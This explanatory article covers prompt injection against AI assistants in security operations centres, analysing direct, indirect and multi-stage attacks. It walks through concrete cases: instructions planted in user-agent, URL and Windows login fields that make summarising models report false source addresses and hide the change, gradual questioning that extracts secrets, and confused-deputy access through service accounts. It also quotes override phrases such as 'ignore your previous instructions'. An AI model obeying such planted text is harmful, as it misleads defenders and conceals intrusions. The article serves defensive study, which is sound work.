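# Prompt injection against AI assistants in security operations: direct, indirect and multi-stage attacks and their effects

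## What a security operations assistant does and how prompt injection reaches it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a higher-trust party, such as the application's designer. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. SOCs now use language models to read their evidence, much of which is written by intruders.

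An attacker's text can reach the model even when the request carrying it is blocked. For example, someone sends a public web server a request that tries to insert a database command through a form. A filter in front of the server recognises the attempt, blocks it and records the time, the source address, the requested page and the "user agent", a field in which the browser identifies itself. Any client can put any text in that field, and the attacker has used it for a sentence asking a language model to describe the event as routine. When an analyst later asks an assistant to summarise the morning's blocked requests, the assistant's software copies the record, including that sentence, into the model's input. The security company LevelBlue has built test cases of this type around the user-agent field and the log-in records of a remote-access service.

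### From sensor to analyst

The filter is one of many sensors. Others sit on laptops and servers, on network links and in cloud accounts, and most of them send their records to a SIEM (security information and event management) system. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) calls the SIEM the analytical backbone of several SOCs because it gathers logs in one place and correlates events from different sensors as they arrive. When a pattern matches a rule, the SIEM raises an alert, and an analyst performs triage, deciding whether the alert is real and urgent or can be closed.

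*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that the vast majority of security alerts do not correspond to an actionable threat, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports that overwhelmed analysts can often investigate only a limited number of alerts. This has led to interest in SOC assistants, which are language models that help with security operations by answering questions about evidence or by acting on it.

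Given the blocked request, such an assistant could do four jobs. It could summarise the request along with a few hundred others in a paragraph for the shift report. It could classify the request as benign, suspicious or malicious. It could also recommend a response, such as blocking the source address, or carry out that response itself. The harm from an injected sentence depends on the job: a missing line in the report, a wrongly closed alert, bad advice that a person may still catch, or a wrong action that has already been taken.

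It is hard to tell how far along that range real SOCs have moved. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes growing use of LLMs to summarise logs and triage alerts. The best usage data come from a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months, summarised in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Understanding, analysing and generating commands made up 31% of the queries, and writing and editing text another 22%. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of what they saw, and rarely left a high-stakes decision to the model. But the study covered only one organisation, and the model is now old.

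Newer designs are agents, language models that choose and call tools over several steps to finish a task. A tool is a function that other software runs on the model's behalf, such as a SIEM search, a lookup of an address's reputation, or a command to disconnect a laptop from the network. Many products connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the benchmark from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, each system starts from a single alert, searches a live SIEM for supporting evidence and decides whether to escalate the alert. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that adds threat intelligence and the importance of the affected machine to each alert, then escalates or closes it. The agent caught all the real threats in a test, compared with 75% for a set of fixed rules, but the test had only six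 alerts and the difference was one alert.

In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, John Seymour describes teams building agents into every stage of security operations, including autonomous response. In Help Net Security's *Bringing AI into the SOC means watching for shadow AI* (2026), Vince Stoffer of the network-security firm Corelight says that users of agents triage faster and see fewer false positives, but he still wants a human to approve any blocking or response.

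### What the model reads

For each answer, a language model receives one long text, its context, which other software assembles. The model does not read the SIEM directly. For the blocked request, the context would start with the developer's instructions, which set the assistant's role and rules, followed by the analyst's question and then the log records. A search step may have selected those records from a large store, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the assistant is an agent, the context also includes the result of every tool call so far.

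*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) illustrates how little may separate these parts. In its simplest test set-up, the program flattens each log into pairs of field names and values and appends them to the user's message, so the sentence from the browser field arrives in the same message as the analyst's request.

The model processes all of this as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, traces the whole problem to this process, because the model has no internal category for "data" or "instruction".

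*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database engine never executes the value, whatever it contains. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures then in use.

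As partial substitutes, developers can mark which parts of the context are data, and they can train a model to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Both make injection harder. But the database's separation holds for every possible input, whereas the model has only learned a tendency, so an attacker can look for wording on which it fails. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. That conclusion is about guarantees, and only tests can show how often an attack works against a given model.

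He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The term suits a SOC assistant because the person who sent the blocked request cannot read any of the SIEM, while the assistant can read most of it and, in some designs, can also disconnect machines.

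### From chatbot trick to indirect injection

The first widely noticed examples date from September 2022. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, and the model followed it, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, and pointed out that the problem mattered because developers were building products by appending user input to a fixed prompt. Within days, Twitter users were getting a recruitment startup's automated account to post absurd replies.

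In all these cases the attacker typed instructions into the system. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, an email or a document that the application will fetch. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They also listed Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, among the products already connecting models to outside data, so the attack was relevant to security operations from the start.

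*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks have since grown from single tricks into multistep operations that resemble malware. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

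### Direct, indirect and multi-stage

In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends instructions through the assistant's own input channel, typically the chat box. NIST (2025) describes this attacker as the primary user of the system. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in outside content that the assistant later reads. NIST notes that this often harms the primary user.

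Multi-stage prompt injection needs several linked steps, such as one tool result that leads the agent to fetch a second instruction. Both direct and indirect injections can be multi-stage. Greshake and colleagues described the fetching variant as a way to hide an attack, since the text the attacker plants first can be very short.

Discussions of prompt injection often fail to separate the channel by which a text arrives, the attacker's wording, and the number of steps that follow. People confuse channel with wording because most early direct attacks used some form of "ignore your previous instructions", so that phrase came to stand for direct injection. An attacker can also write the phrase into a log field. Pandey and Bhujang did this and named the wording "direct override", although every attack in their study is indirect. In their other wordings, the attacker falsely claims an administrator's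 authority, imitates the formatting of the assistant's own trusted output, or presents the text as encoded. An attacker could also type any of these into a chat box.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) counts payloads, the texts an attacker plants to steer the model, rather than steps. A single payload can set off a long sequence of actions. The paper's example of a real attack with several payloads involved Devin, a coding agent. Instructions on one web page got the agent to serve its own files over a local connection and open a second page. Instructions on the second page got it to open that connection to the internet and give away the address. If one page had contained the entire plan, the agent would have carried out much the same actions, but the attack would have had only one payload.

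In a SOC, the number of payloads in an attack can be higher or lower than the number of steps. One log field could contain an instruction for an agent to search for a password and then copy it into a ticket, which is one payload with several steps. Two log entries could also each hold half of an instruction that makes sense only when the model reads both in one batch. That attack has two payloads and one step, and a filter that inspects entries one at a time might find nothing wrong with either half.

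### Nine dimensions

The payload count is one of nine dimensions in Chang and colleagues' November 2026 taxonomy of indirect injection. Each dimension has two categories and was included because a change of category changes which defences can help. The paper illustrates the dimensions mostly with invoices and emails, but the examples below apply them to a SOC.

| Dimension | Categories | Illustration from a SOC |
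|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | Policy treats log text as outside content, or as the defender's own data |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | One browser field, or two entries that complete each other |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | The analyst's screen shows the field, or leaves it out |
| Interpretability | Direct or needs transformation | Plain English, or text that a reader must first decode |
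| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Applies at once, or only if the analyst asks about a certain server |
| Agent state | Unchanged or modified | One bad summary, or a false rule in the assistant's memory |
| Topic relation | On-topic or off-topic | Asks for a lower severity on this alert, or for something unrelated |
| Intended effect | Tool selection or content only | Adds a tool call, or changes only what the assistant writes |
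| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | A false verdict, or a correct verdict plus a hidden extra action |

A SOC assistant needs provenance for every field in a SIEM record, which means a record of where the data came from and who could have written it. A single source label for the whole SIEM is too coarse. A designer may well mark all its output as trusted because the defender owns it, even though the browser field in a record can contain text written by the attacker.

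The taxonomy also takes the user's task into account when classifying an instruction, because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate order depending on the setting. A SOC's written response procedures contain many instructions that the assistant should follow when an analyst asks it to. If one of those instructions appears in a browser field, the assistant should report it as evidence.

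The sentence in the blocked request is on-topic and affects only content. It is meant to change the answer to the analyst's question and requires no unusual tool. Chang and colleagues point out that defences which restrict an agent's actions can block some off-topic requests but may miss corrupted content, since the agent still does what its plan allows. When they applied their scheme to nine existing benchmarks, they found that most concentrate on visible, single-payload, plainly worded, unconditional attacks that leave no lasting change in the agent. Even together, the nine leave 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories untested. A low attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted, as each study defines it) may therefore reflect only a small part of what a SOC faces.

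### The pasted script

An analyst finds a script on an infected laptop, pastes it into the chat and asks what it does. The attacker has put a comment in the script instructing the model to call it harmless. This is closer to indirect than direct injection, even though the text came in through the chat box, because the attacker wrote the comment to deceive the analyst.

Brodt and colleagues call an injection direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when the user is the victim. By that test, the script is an indirect injection. It is also indirect under the definitions above, because the analyst, not the attacker, sent it to the assistant. Greshake and colleagues anticipated a similar attack, which they called "user-driven injection", where a person copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the instruction inside.

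The channel still matters because software that assigns trust by channel will treat the entire message as the analyst's own words. A guardrail (a separate filter that inspects text going into or coming out of a model) will also miss the script if it checks only retrieved logs. The taxonomy of Chang and colleagues sensibly excludes the user's own instructions from indirect injection, but in this message only the question is the analyst's instruction, and the script is material to be analyzed. This situation is probably common, since commands were the largest theme in the field study of 45 analysts and some of them presumably came from evidence.

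### Three attackers

The weakest attacker worth planning for is an outsider who can only generate traffic that the defender logs. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to alter logs after the SIEM has ingested them. This attacker knows that a model reads the logs but has not seen its prompt. The attacker can still put text in the user-agent string, the requested URL, the request body, domain name lookups and attempted usernames. Delivery takes no extra work, because the defender records the traffic by design and the request that carries the intrusion can also carry the instruction. However, log fields limit the length of the text, and the attacker normally cannot see the assistant's answer. Some fields also do not survive a real logging pipeline, which is one of the things Seymour set out to test.

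An attacker with a foothold on a monitored machine can plant text in more places. An endpoint sensor records file names, running commands, scripts and scheduled tasks, and whoever controls the machine can choose many of them. Sometimes the attacker needs very little control. LevelBlue's test, which models an internal SIEM with many servers reporting to it, relied on the fact that any user can attempt to log in and Windows logs the attempt even if it fails. This text comes from inside the organisation, so a policy that distrusts only external sources would treat it as trusted. An attacker with a foothold may also be able to edit internal documents that the assistant searches.

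The third attacker can use the assistant directly, either as a dishonest employee or through a stolen analyst account. NIST calls this query access, as distinct from control over a resource that the model will read, and direct injection requires it. This attacker can try different wordings and read every reply, which the outsider and the intruder on a laptop normally cannot do. The goals also differ. Someone who already holds an analyst's account has less need to disguise a blocked request than to extract information that the assistant can access but the account cannot: the developer's instructions, private data in the context, or the output of tools that run with higher privileges than the analyst's own.

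## Direct injection through the analyst's chat window

A dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen analyst account can type into a SOC assistant. A customer of a managed security provider, which runs a SOC for many companies, can also do so if the provider lets customers ask the assistant about their own alerts.

Each of them can already read some data. An employee of the SOC can probably see most of the SIEM, so injection would mainly add material that the SOC keeps from its own staff, such as an investigation into that employee. An intruder with a stolen account has the same rights but knows the network less well. Microsoft describes its Security Copilot as turning plain-language questions into database queries for staff at all skill levels, and the intruder gets the same help. The intruder could also ask which of last night's alerts are related and learn how much of the intrusion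 the SOC has noticed. The customer would be after other customers' data. The security company Tenable demonstrated a similar leak outside security operations, using a simple typed injection to make a test agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio disclose several customers' records.

The thief can ask about alerts without injection, because the account already has permission to see the answers. Injection matters only when an ordinary request would fail, and its effect then depends on whose permissions the assistant uses when it calls a tool.

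### Acting with the user's permissions

In one design, the assistant passes the user's identity to every system it queries. Microsoft calls this "on-behalf-of" authentication and uses it for Security Copilot. The product's "contributor" role lets an analyst open a chat but gives no access to security data. The analyst also needs a Sentinel role to ask about incidents in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, and an Intune role to ask about device policies in Intune.

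Suppose an intruder steals the account of an analyst who has the Sentinel role but not the Intune one. The intruder types a message telling the model to ignore its rules and list every device policy, and the model follows the instruction and calls the Intune tool. Intune rejects the call because it carries the analyst's identity, so the intruder gets no data even though the injection worked on the model. The intruder can get Sentinel incidents just by asking, because the analyst's account already has access to them.

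CrowdStrike promises the same limit for its assistant, Charlotte AI, which it says never shows users anything they are not cleared to see. Microsoft documents some exceptions for Security Copilot. A plugin, which connects Security Copilot to another service, may require its own authentication, and Microsoft says this then replaces the on-behalf-of method. If a plugin used one powerful shared key, every user would have that key's access, though Microsoft has each user set up the preinstalled plugins separately. Shared chats are another exception, because a colleague who receives a link to a saved session can read all its results even without access to the underlying data.

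### Acting through a service account

In the other design, the assistant has its own account with enough rights to serve all its users. Suppose a SOC lets only two investigators read cases about suspected employees. Both use the assistant, so its account can read those cases. A junior analyst without access to the case database asks the assistant to summarise any case that mentions the analyst's own name. The database receives the request from the assistant's account and returns the records. The only remaining barrier is an instruction telling the model not to discuss such cases with junior staff, which prompt injection can override.

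This is the confused deputy problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set $R$ of permitted pairs, each consisting of an actor and a resource that the actor may use. An action that reaches a resource $s_{target}$ is a confused-deputy attack when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

In the paper's example, a user who isn't allowed to open the personnel database requests all employees' salaries through an agent that is allowed to open it. The definition doesn't require the user to trick the agent. If nothing outside the model checks the user's rights, an ordinary request may be enough, and the attacker needs an injection only when the developer has told the model to refuse such requests.

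*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) therefore treats the model as untrusted. It assumes injection succeeds and examines whether the surrounding software still executes the model's proposed call. Its attacker plants text in documents instead of typing it, but the same safeguard applies here. Ordinary code would check the junior analyst's rights before each call and block this one, whatever the model wrote.

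Elastic's *Kibana 9.4.4 Security Update (ESA-2026-83)* (2026) describes a case where that check was missing in Kibana, the interface to Elastic's SIEM. Kibana's Agent Builder could create and run a tool that used another Kibana feature without correctly verifying that the user held the privileges for that feature. Users could gain privileges and possibly read information they were not authorised to see. Version 9.4.4 fixed the flaw. Elastic's *Kibana 9.4.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-89)* (2026) describes much the same mistake in a feature that suggests values as a user fills in a form. The feature queried endpoint data with Kibana's internal account, so users without read access could retrieve command lines, which often contain passwords and tokens.

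Agents that run in the background need an identity even when nobody is logged in. Microsoft lets administrators create a dedicated identity for an agent or have it inherit an existing user's access. For its Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees report, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with only the permissions the task requires. It also tells administrators to make sure the people monitoring the agent have equal or higher permissions. With those permissions, they could already open anything the agent's output shows them.

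Even when this agent's permissions match the analyst's, an analyst can still gain from misusing it, because analysts can also teach it in plain language. An analyst who is allowed to close one alert can save a "lesson" that leads the agent to dismiss similar emails in future, and the lesson would presumably outlast the analyst's account. Microsoft acknowledges the risk that a malicious user could poison the agent's memory. Administrators choose who may give feedback, and they can view, edit and delete what the agent has stored.

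### From blunt orders to innocent questions

Brodt and colleagues trace a shift from blunt overrides, such as "ignore your previous instructions", to invented personas and role-play, and later to conversations that gradually change the model's behaviour over many turns. They call this stage "privilege escalation", meaning that the attacker gets the model to do something it was trained or told not to do, while the account's rights stay the same.

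In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) assume that existing controls mostly stop single blunt demands because these are easy to spot. This assumption looks optimistic for agents with tools, since direct injection succeeded against 17 of the 18 models tested in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025).

A less conspicuous attack is a false claim of authority, in which the user says that they manage the SOC or that the legal department has approved the request. This can work only if the model controls access. In the example of the restricted cases, the login system already identifies the user as a junior analyst, and the claim would not affect a check that used this information.

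Other attackers want the developer's hidden instructions. Zenity Labs' *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* describes extracting them from Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot, although Microsoft had put considerable effort into protecting them. In a SOC, such instructions might list the assistant's tools and its rules for closing alerts, which would help an attacker plan an intrusion that the assistant would dismiss. Access-control flaws can also expose an agent's instructions. Elastic's *Kibana 9.4.5, 9.5.1 Security Update (ESA-2026-124)* (2026) reports that Kibana sometimes checked the ownership of private agents by username alone, so a user could read and alter the agent of someone with the same username in a different login system.

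### Piecing together a secret

Balashov and colleagues studied attackers who seek confidential information without asking for it directly. They simulated a corporate assistant, similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could search internal documents and emails. It had instructions not to reveal confidential content, along with a classifier meant to detect injections. The attacker could chat with the assistant and knew roughly how such systems work, but had not seen its instructions or the confidential documents.

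In the main example, the assistant refuses to reveal a secret nine-digit project code. The attacker first gets it to confirm the code's format, then asks whether the first digit is in the upper half of the range, presenting this as a query about a sorting problem. After narrowing down each digit with further questions, the attacker asks the assistant to confirm the complete number. In other variants, the attacker asks the assistant to guess a blacked-out word in a sentence, or to reply with one of two harmless messages depending on whether a password contains a certain letter.

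The paper measures progress in bits. A random nine-digit code has an entropy of $H(S) = \log_2(10^9)$, or about 30 bits. The total leakage is the sum of what each answer adds to the earlier ones, so if no answer adds more than $\ell$ bits, $T$ answers can reveal at most $T\ell$. To learn the whole secret, the attacker therefore needs

$$T \geq \frac{H(S)}{\ell}.$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so recovering the code takes about 30 questions. Halving the options digit by digit takes 31 on average and 36 at most. A defender can slow the attack by reducing what each answer reveals, but a patient attacker will still recover the code unless something also limits the number of questions.

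Balashov and colleagues report that the attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. That is more than 20 correct words per turn, so the assistant must have been passing on whole phrases. They also report extracting an n-bit secret, such as an access key, with over 99% success using about n yes-or-no questions, which would require almost perfect answers. If each answer were right 99% of the time, the attacker would have only a 28% chance of getting all 128 bits of a key right on the first pass, and would have to repeat questions. Combining several defences prevented complete extraction in more than 95% of attack conversations.

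These percentages deserve little weight. The paper does not name the model under attack, and it refers readers to an evaluation in section 4.5, which does not exist. For what appears to be the same detector, it gives a detection rate of 96% in the introduction and 75% in a results table, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The citation for one of its defences leads to an unrelated paper on watermarking. The reasoning about bits holds regardless.

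The set-up also assumes that the secret reaches the model's context even though the user is not allowed to read it. Balashov and colleagues say that the search step should ideally return nothing to such a user. Gradual questioning gets around a model's refusals, but it cannot extract a document that access controls have kept out of the context.

Persistent questioning has worked on a live product, the consumer version of Copilot, which is not a security assistant. Alger (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis asked it how to make a prompt run automatically. Copilot first answered that this required the user's intent, but when they kept asking, it eventually revealed a weakness that they could use to steal data. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

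### Published evidence on security assistants

There is little public evidence of typed attacks on named security assistants. Microsoft reports "strong protection rates" for Security Copilot in tests that included prompt injection. It also reports a red-team exercise on its agents, but gives no figures for either. CrowdStrike's promise about Charlotte AI comes from a product page. The advisories from Elastic and Splunk mostly describe ordinary access-control faults around the assistant, which a logged-in user could exploit without prompt injection.

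Splunk (2025) disclosed a flaw that is close to prompt injection. Its MCP Server app lets models query Splunk's SIEM and is supposed to accept only approved commands. A user with access to the query tool could bypass this restriction by nesting other commands inside a search. A model acting on an injected instruction could presumably have written the same query. Splunk fixed the flaw in version 0.2.4. In June 2026, it fixed another flaw in its AI Toolkit, where the default list of permitted domains was so loose that a low-privileged user could trigger requests to an attacker's server (Splunk, 2026).

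The closest published attack on a Google assistant came through logs instead of the chat window. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* covers the attack, which involved Gemini Cloud Assist, a tool for managing cloud systems. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Google Security Operations SIEM Tenant Service Account* (2025) describes a flaw in the job scheduler of Google's SIEM product that leaked the access token of a highly privileged service account. The flaw did not involve a language model, but an assistant running under such an account would have the same high privileges.

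The lack of advisories may mean that typed attacks on these products rarely work, or that few outsiders have tested the products, since they sit behind a corporate login.

### Access and the named account

*AI prompt injection attacks*, by the SIEM vendor ManageEngine, argues that indirect injection is more dangerous for a SOC than direct injection. A direct attacker usually needs access to the security platform, and so is usually an insider or someone using a stolen account. Attacks typed into the chat window also leave a record. Elastic keeps chat histories and model logs so that its customers can write rules to detect these attacks.

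An attacker doesn't always need access to the chat window, because a link can fill in the chat box for someone else. Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons that carried hidden instructions into the visitor's assistant. In the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*, Varonis combined a prompt delivered this way with two other flaws to steal data. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attacker needed no authorisation. Brodt and colleagues would class these attacks as indirect because the user is the victim, but the text arrives as the user's request and is logged under the user's name. Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, and neither case involved a security assistant.

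The name in the log can mislead in other ways. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the log names the analyst who owns it. Splunk (2026) found that its MCP Server app had been writing session tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, to an internal log in readable form. An administrator who copied one could probably have acted as that user. Chat histories can also be altered. Elastic's *Kibana 8.16.3, 8.17.2 Security Update (ESA-2026-51)* (2026) fixed a flaw that let one user modify another's conversation with the AI Assistant if they knew the conversation's hard-to-guess identifier. If the assistant works through a service account, the database may record only that account, so investigators need the assistant's own log to identify the person.

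Gradual questioning can leave a complete and accurate record in which every line looks like normal work. Even if Balashov and colleagues' detector performs as shown in their table, it would miss a quarter of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. A SOC with 1,000 legitimate conversations a month would also get 50 false alarms a month, on top of the alerts it already struggles to read.

ManageEngine's ranking is still reasonable for an assistant that acts with the user's permissions, since a dishonest analyst gains little by deceiving the model. The ranking is much harder to justify when the assistant runs on a broad service account and doesn't check the user's rights, because even the least trusted user can then try to get at everything the account can access.

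## Indirect injection through logs, alerts and suspicious files

An outsider without an account can't type into a SOC assistant, but can cause events that the defender's systems record. An intruder can also leave a script or program on a machine for an analyst to find and give to a model. Either way, other software processes the planted text before a model reads it, and may shorten, change or discard it.

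### The path from a request to the context

In the earlier example of the blocked web request, the attacker first has to get the sentence in the user-agent field to a system that keeps records. A proxy in front of the web server may reject an odd request or rewrite some of its headers. If the traffic is encrypted, a network sensor that cannot decrypt it cannot read the user agent, although the web server can.

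The receiving software then determines what goes into the log. One widely used web-server log format leaves out the user agent, while its extended version includes it. Few web servers log the body of a request, though a filter may keep the part that triggered a block. Software may also replace quotation marks and line breaks with codes, or cut long messages short. An older version of syslog, the standard that many systems use to send log messages, limits each message to 1,024 bytes.

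The security vendor PointGuard AI describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. OpenClaw wrote unfiltered header values from incoming connections, including the user agent, into its logs. A model that later read those logs to help with debugging could have taken the values as guidance. The patched version cleans or shortens the values before logging them.

Next, a parser splits the record into named fields and the SIEM stores them. The parser may reduce the user agent to a browser name, a version and an operating system, which removes the injected sentence unless the original string is also kept. Many parsers do keep it in a separate field, because investigators use unusual user agents to link attacks. The SIEM may also merge repeated events, so that 500 failed log-ins become one record with a single sample username. Some organisations drop routine records to save money.

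The sentence can then sit in storage for weeks. Karanjai and colleagues call this "passive prompt injection", because nothing happens until an analyst asks the model a question. The question determines which records the assistant fetches. A request to summarise the morning's blocked traffic would bring up the attacker's record, but a question about failed log-ins would not. The question also affects which fields come back. If the analyst asks only how many requests each address sent, a database can count them and return the totals without any user agents.

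Finally, a program copies the results into the context. It may cap the number of records, shorten long fields or pass on only a sample. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), the model infers the log's format from a sample of lines, then writes code that reads the whole log. A sentence planted outside the sample isn't in the prompt the model uses to write that code.

The paper acknowledges that an attacker could still craft a line in the hope that it lands in the sample. Its prompt therefore tells the model to treat the lines as examples of format, not as commands, but the model may fail to do so. The code runs without outbound network access, so a corrupted script could mislead the analyst but not send the log elsewhere. For less trusted logs, the paper suggests generating the code several times and comparing the results, which would presumably help because a planted line is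 unlikely to appear in every sample.

Alerts give the attacker a more direct route to the assistant, because detection rules often copy values from a record, such as the username in a failed log-in, into the alert's title or description. The attacker's text then reaches even an assistant that reads only alerts, inside a message that the SIEM produced.

Defenders can't simply truncate every field, because the fields are also evidence. A long, strange username may be the only sign that someone was probing a login service.

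### Fields that outsiders can write

The fields open to outsiders differ in how much text they hold and which characters they allow.

| Field | How an outsider writes to it | What limits the text |
|---|---|---|
| Browser identification (user agent) | Sends any web request | Servers cap the size of headers, and basic log formats omit the field |
| Requested web address | Sends any web request | Spaces and many symbols turn into codes, but nearly all web logs include the field |
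| Attempted username | Tries to log in to any service within reach | Limits vary by service, and the documented limit may not apply |
| Domain name queried | Queries the organisation's public name server, or gets an internal machine to look up a name | At most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots, and normally only letters, digits and hyphens |
| Email header, such as the subject or the sender's display name | Sends an email | A mail filter may reject the message, but it often logs the subject anyway |

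Error reports can also carry injected prompts. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* covers an attack that used planted errors to steer agents connected to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry, among others. ManageEngine considers any AI that processes untrusted logs, emails or alerts a possible target.

### Neaves's three demonstrations

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three tests in which Tom Neaves, a consultant in its SpiderLabs team, tried several of these fields, each time with a different, unnamed model. Each model received a two-sentence prompt, which described it as a SOC helper that summarises logs, and a log entry containing an instruction.

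The first entry recorded an ordinary visit to a web page. The instruction in the user-agent field was to report a different source address and not mention the change. The model's summary gave the false address. It also shortened the user agent, so an analyst reading the summary would not have seen the instruction. Neaves got the same result by putting the instruction in the requested web address, which is even easier for an attacker because an ordinary browser will send it.

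The second test used SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. Neaves put a similar instruction in the attempted username. The summary showed a failed log-in to "root", the administrator account, and again included the false source address.

The third test involved Windows, which logs the username and domain supplied in a failed log-in. Neaves expected little room for an injected prompt, because the documentation limited usernames to 20 characters. He tried 30, and all 30 appeared in the log. He then put 120 characters in each field, and Windows recorded all 240. He did not look for the upper limit.

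For the attack, he split the instruction between the two fields. He used one part to tell the model to change the workstation's name and address, and the other to tell it not to mention the changes. In its summary, the model reported that the failed log-in came from a payroll workstation at the false address. It also reported that the account had no domain, which hid the second part of the instruction. The model then recommended checking the false address for malicious activity, so the false details also affected its advice.

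The changed address matters more than the changed workstation name. In this type of log-in, the client supplies the workstation name, so an attacker can often fake it without needing to deceive a model. The source address comes from the network connection and is much harder to fake.

Neaves left the Windows test out of his original post in September 2025 while he was in contact with the vendor. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* later identified the vendor as Microsoft. Microsoft's security response centre decided the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. This decision is defensible, since Windows was accurately recording what the client sent. Shorter fields would have left less room for an instruction, but they would have discarded evidence, and attackers could have moved to another field.

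The tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it works, because LevelBlue prints only one response for each entry. The prompt also did nothing to separate instructions from data, and a commercial product may do better. The original log remained intact in all three tests, so an analyst who opened it would have seen both the true address and the instruction. But assistants exist largely to save analysts from reading the logs themselves. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes these tools as condensing thousands of events into short narratives, and few analysts would check every event behind a narrative.

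### LogInject and fragmented instructions

Karanjai and colleagues measured how often injection through logs succeeds in July 2026, using a benchmark called LogInject-1.0. Of its 12,847 log entries, 2,569 (20%) carry an attack that aims to conceal activity, create false positives, extract information or take over the model's output. Against three production models under baseline conditions, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%.

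The average combines outcomes of very different value to an attacker. An outside attacker benefits as soon as a summary omits the intrusion. Extracted information is useless to that attacker if it appears only on the analyst's screen, so to steal it, the attacker would also need a way to get the data out.

Karanjai and colleagues also spread the attacker's text over several log entries to get past filters that inspect entries one at a time, a technique they call Context Stitching. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time, only seven percentage points below the baseline average.

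Splitting the text therefore does little to weaken the attack once every piece is in the context. Getting the pieces there is harder, because losing one can spoil the whole instruction. If each of four fragments independently had a 90% chance of reaching the context, all four would arrive only 66% of the time. Summarizing a short period of logs helps the attacker, because the context will probably include all the requests sent within a few seconds of each other. A search that picks out individual records may separate them.

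A combination of input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a residual rate of 8.4%. At that rate, an outsider who can send thousands of requests could still succeed.

### What survives a real pipeline

A benchmark of this type mainly measures what a model does with planted text that reaches it. In a working SOC, the text must first get through the earlier steps, so the overall chance of success is a product:

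$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{recorded}) \times P(\text{stored} \mid \text{recorded}) \times P(\text{in context} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{in context}).$$

Each factor after the first is the probability that the text passes one step, given that it passed the previous one. If only half of the planted records reached the context, an 83.4% success rate at the last step would give an overall success rate of about 42%.

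Attackers can make up for some losses by planting many records. If a program passes a random 2% of records to the model, a single planted record has a 2% chance of reaching it, but at least one of 100 would get through about 87% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the injected text is in the user agent field and the parser always discards that field. The attacker then has to find a different field, usually without being able to see which ones the SIEM keeps.

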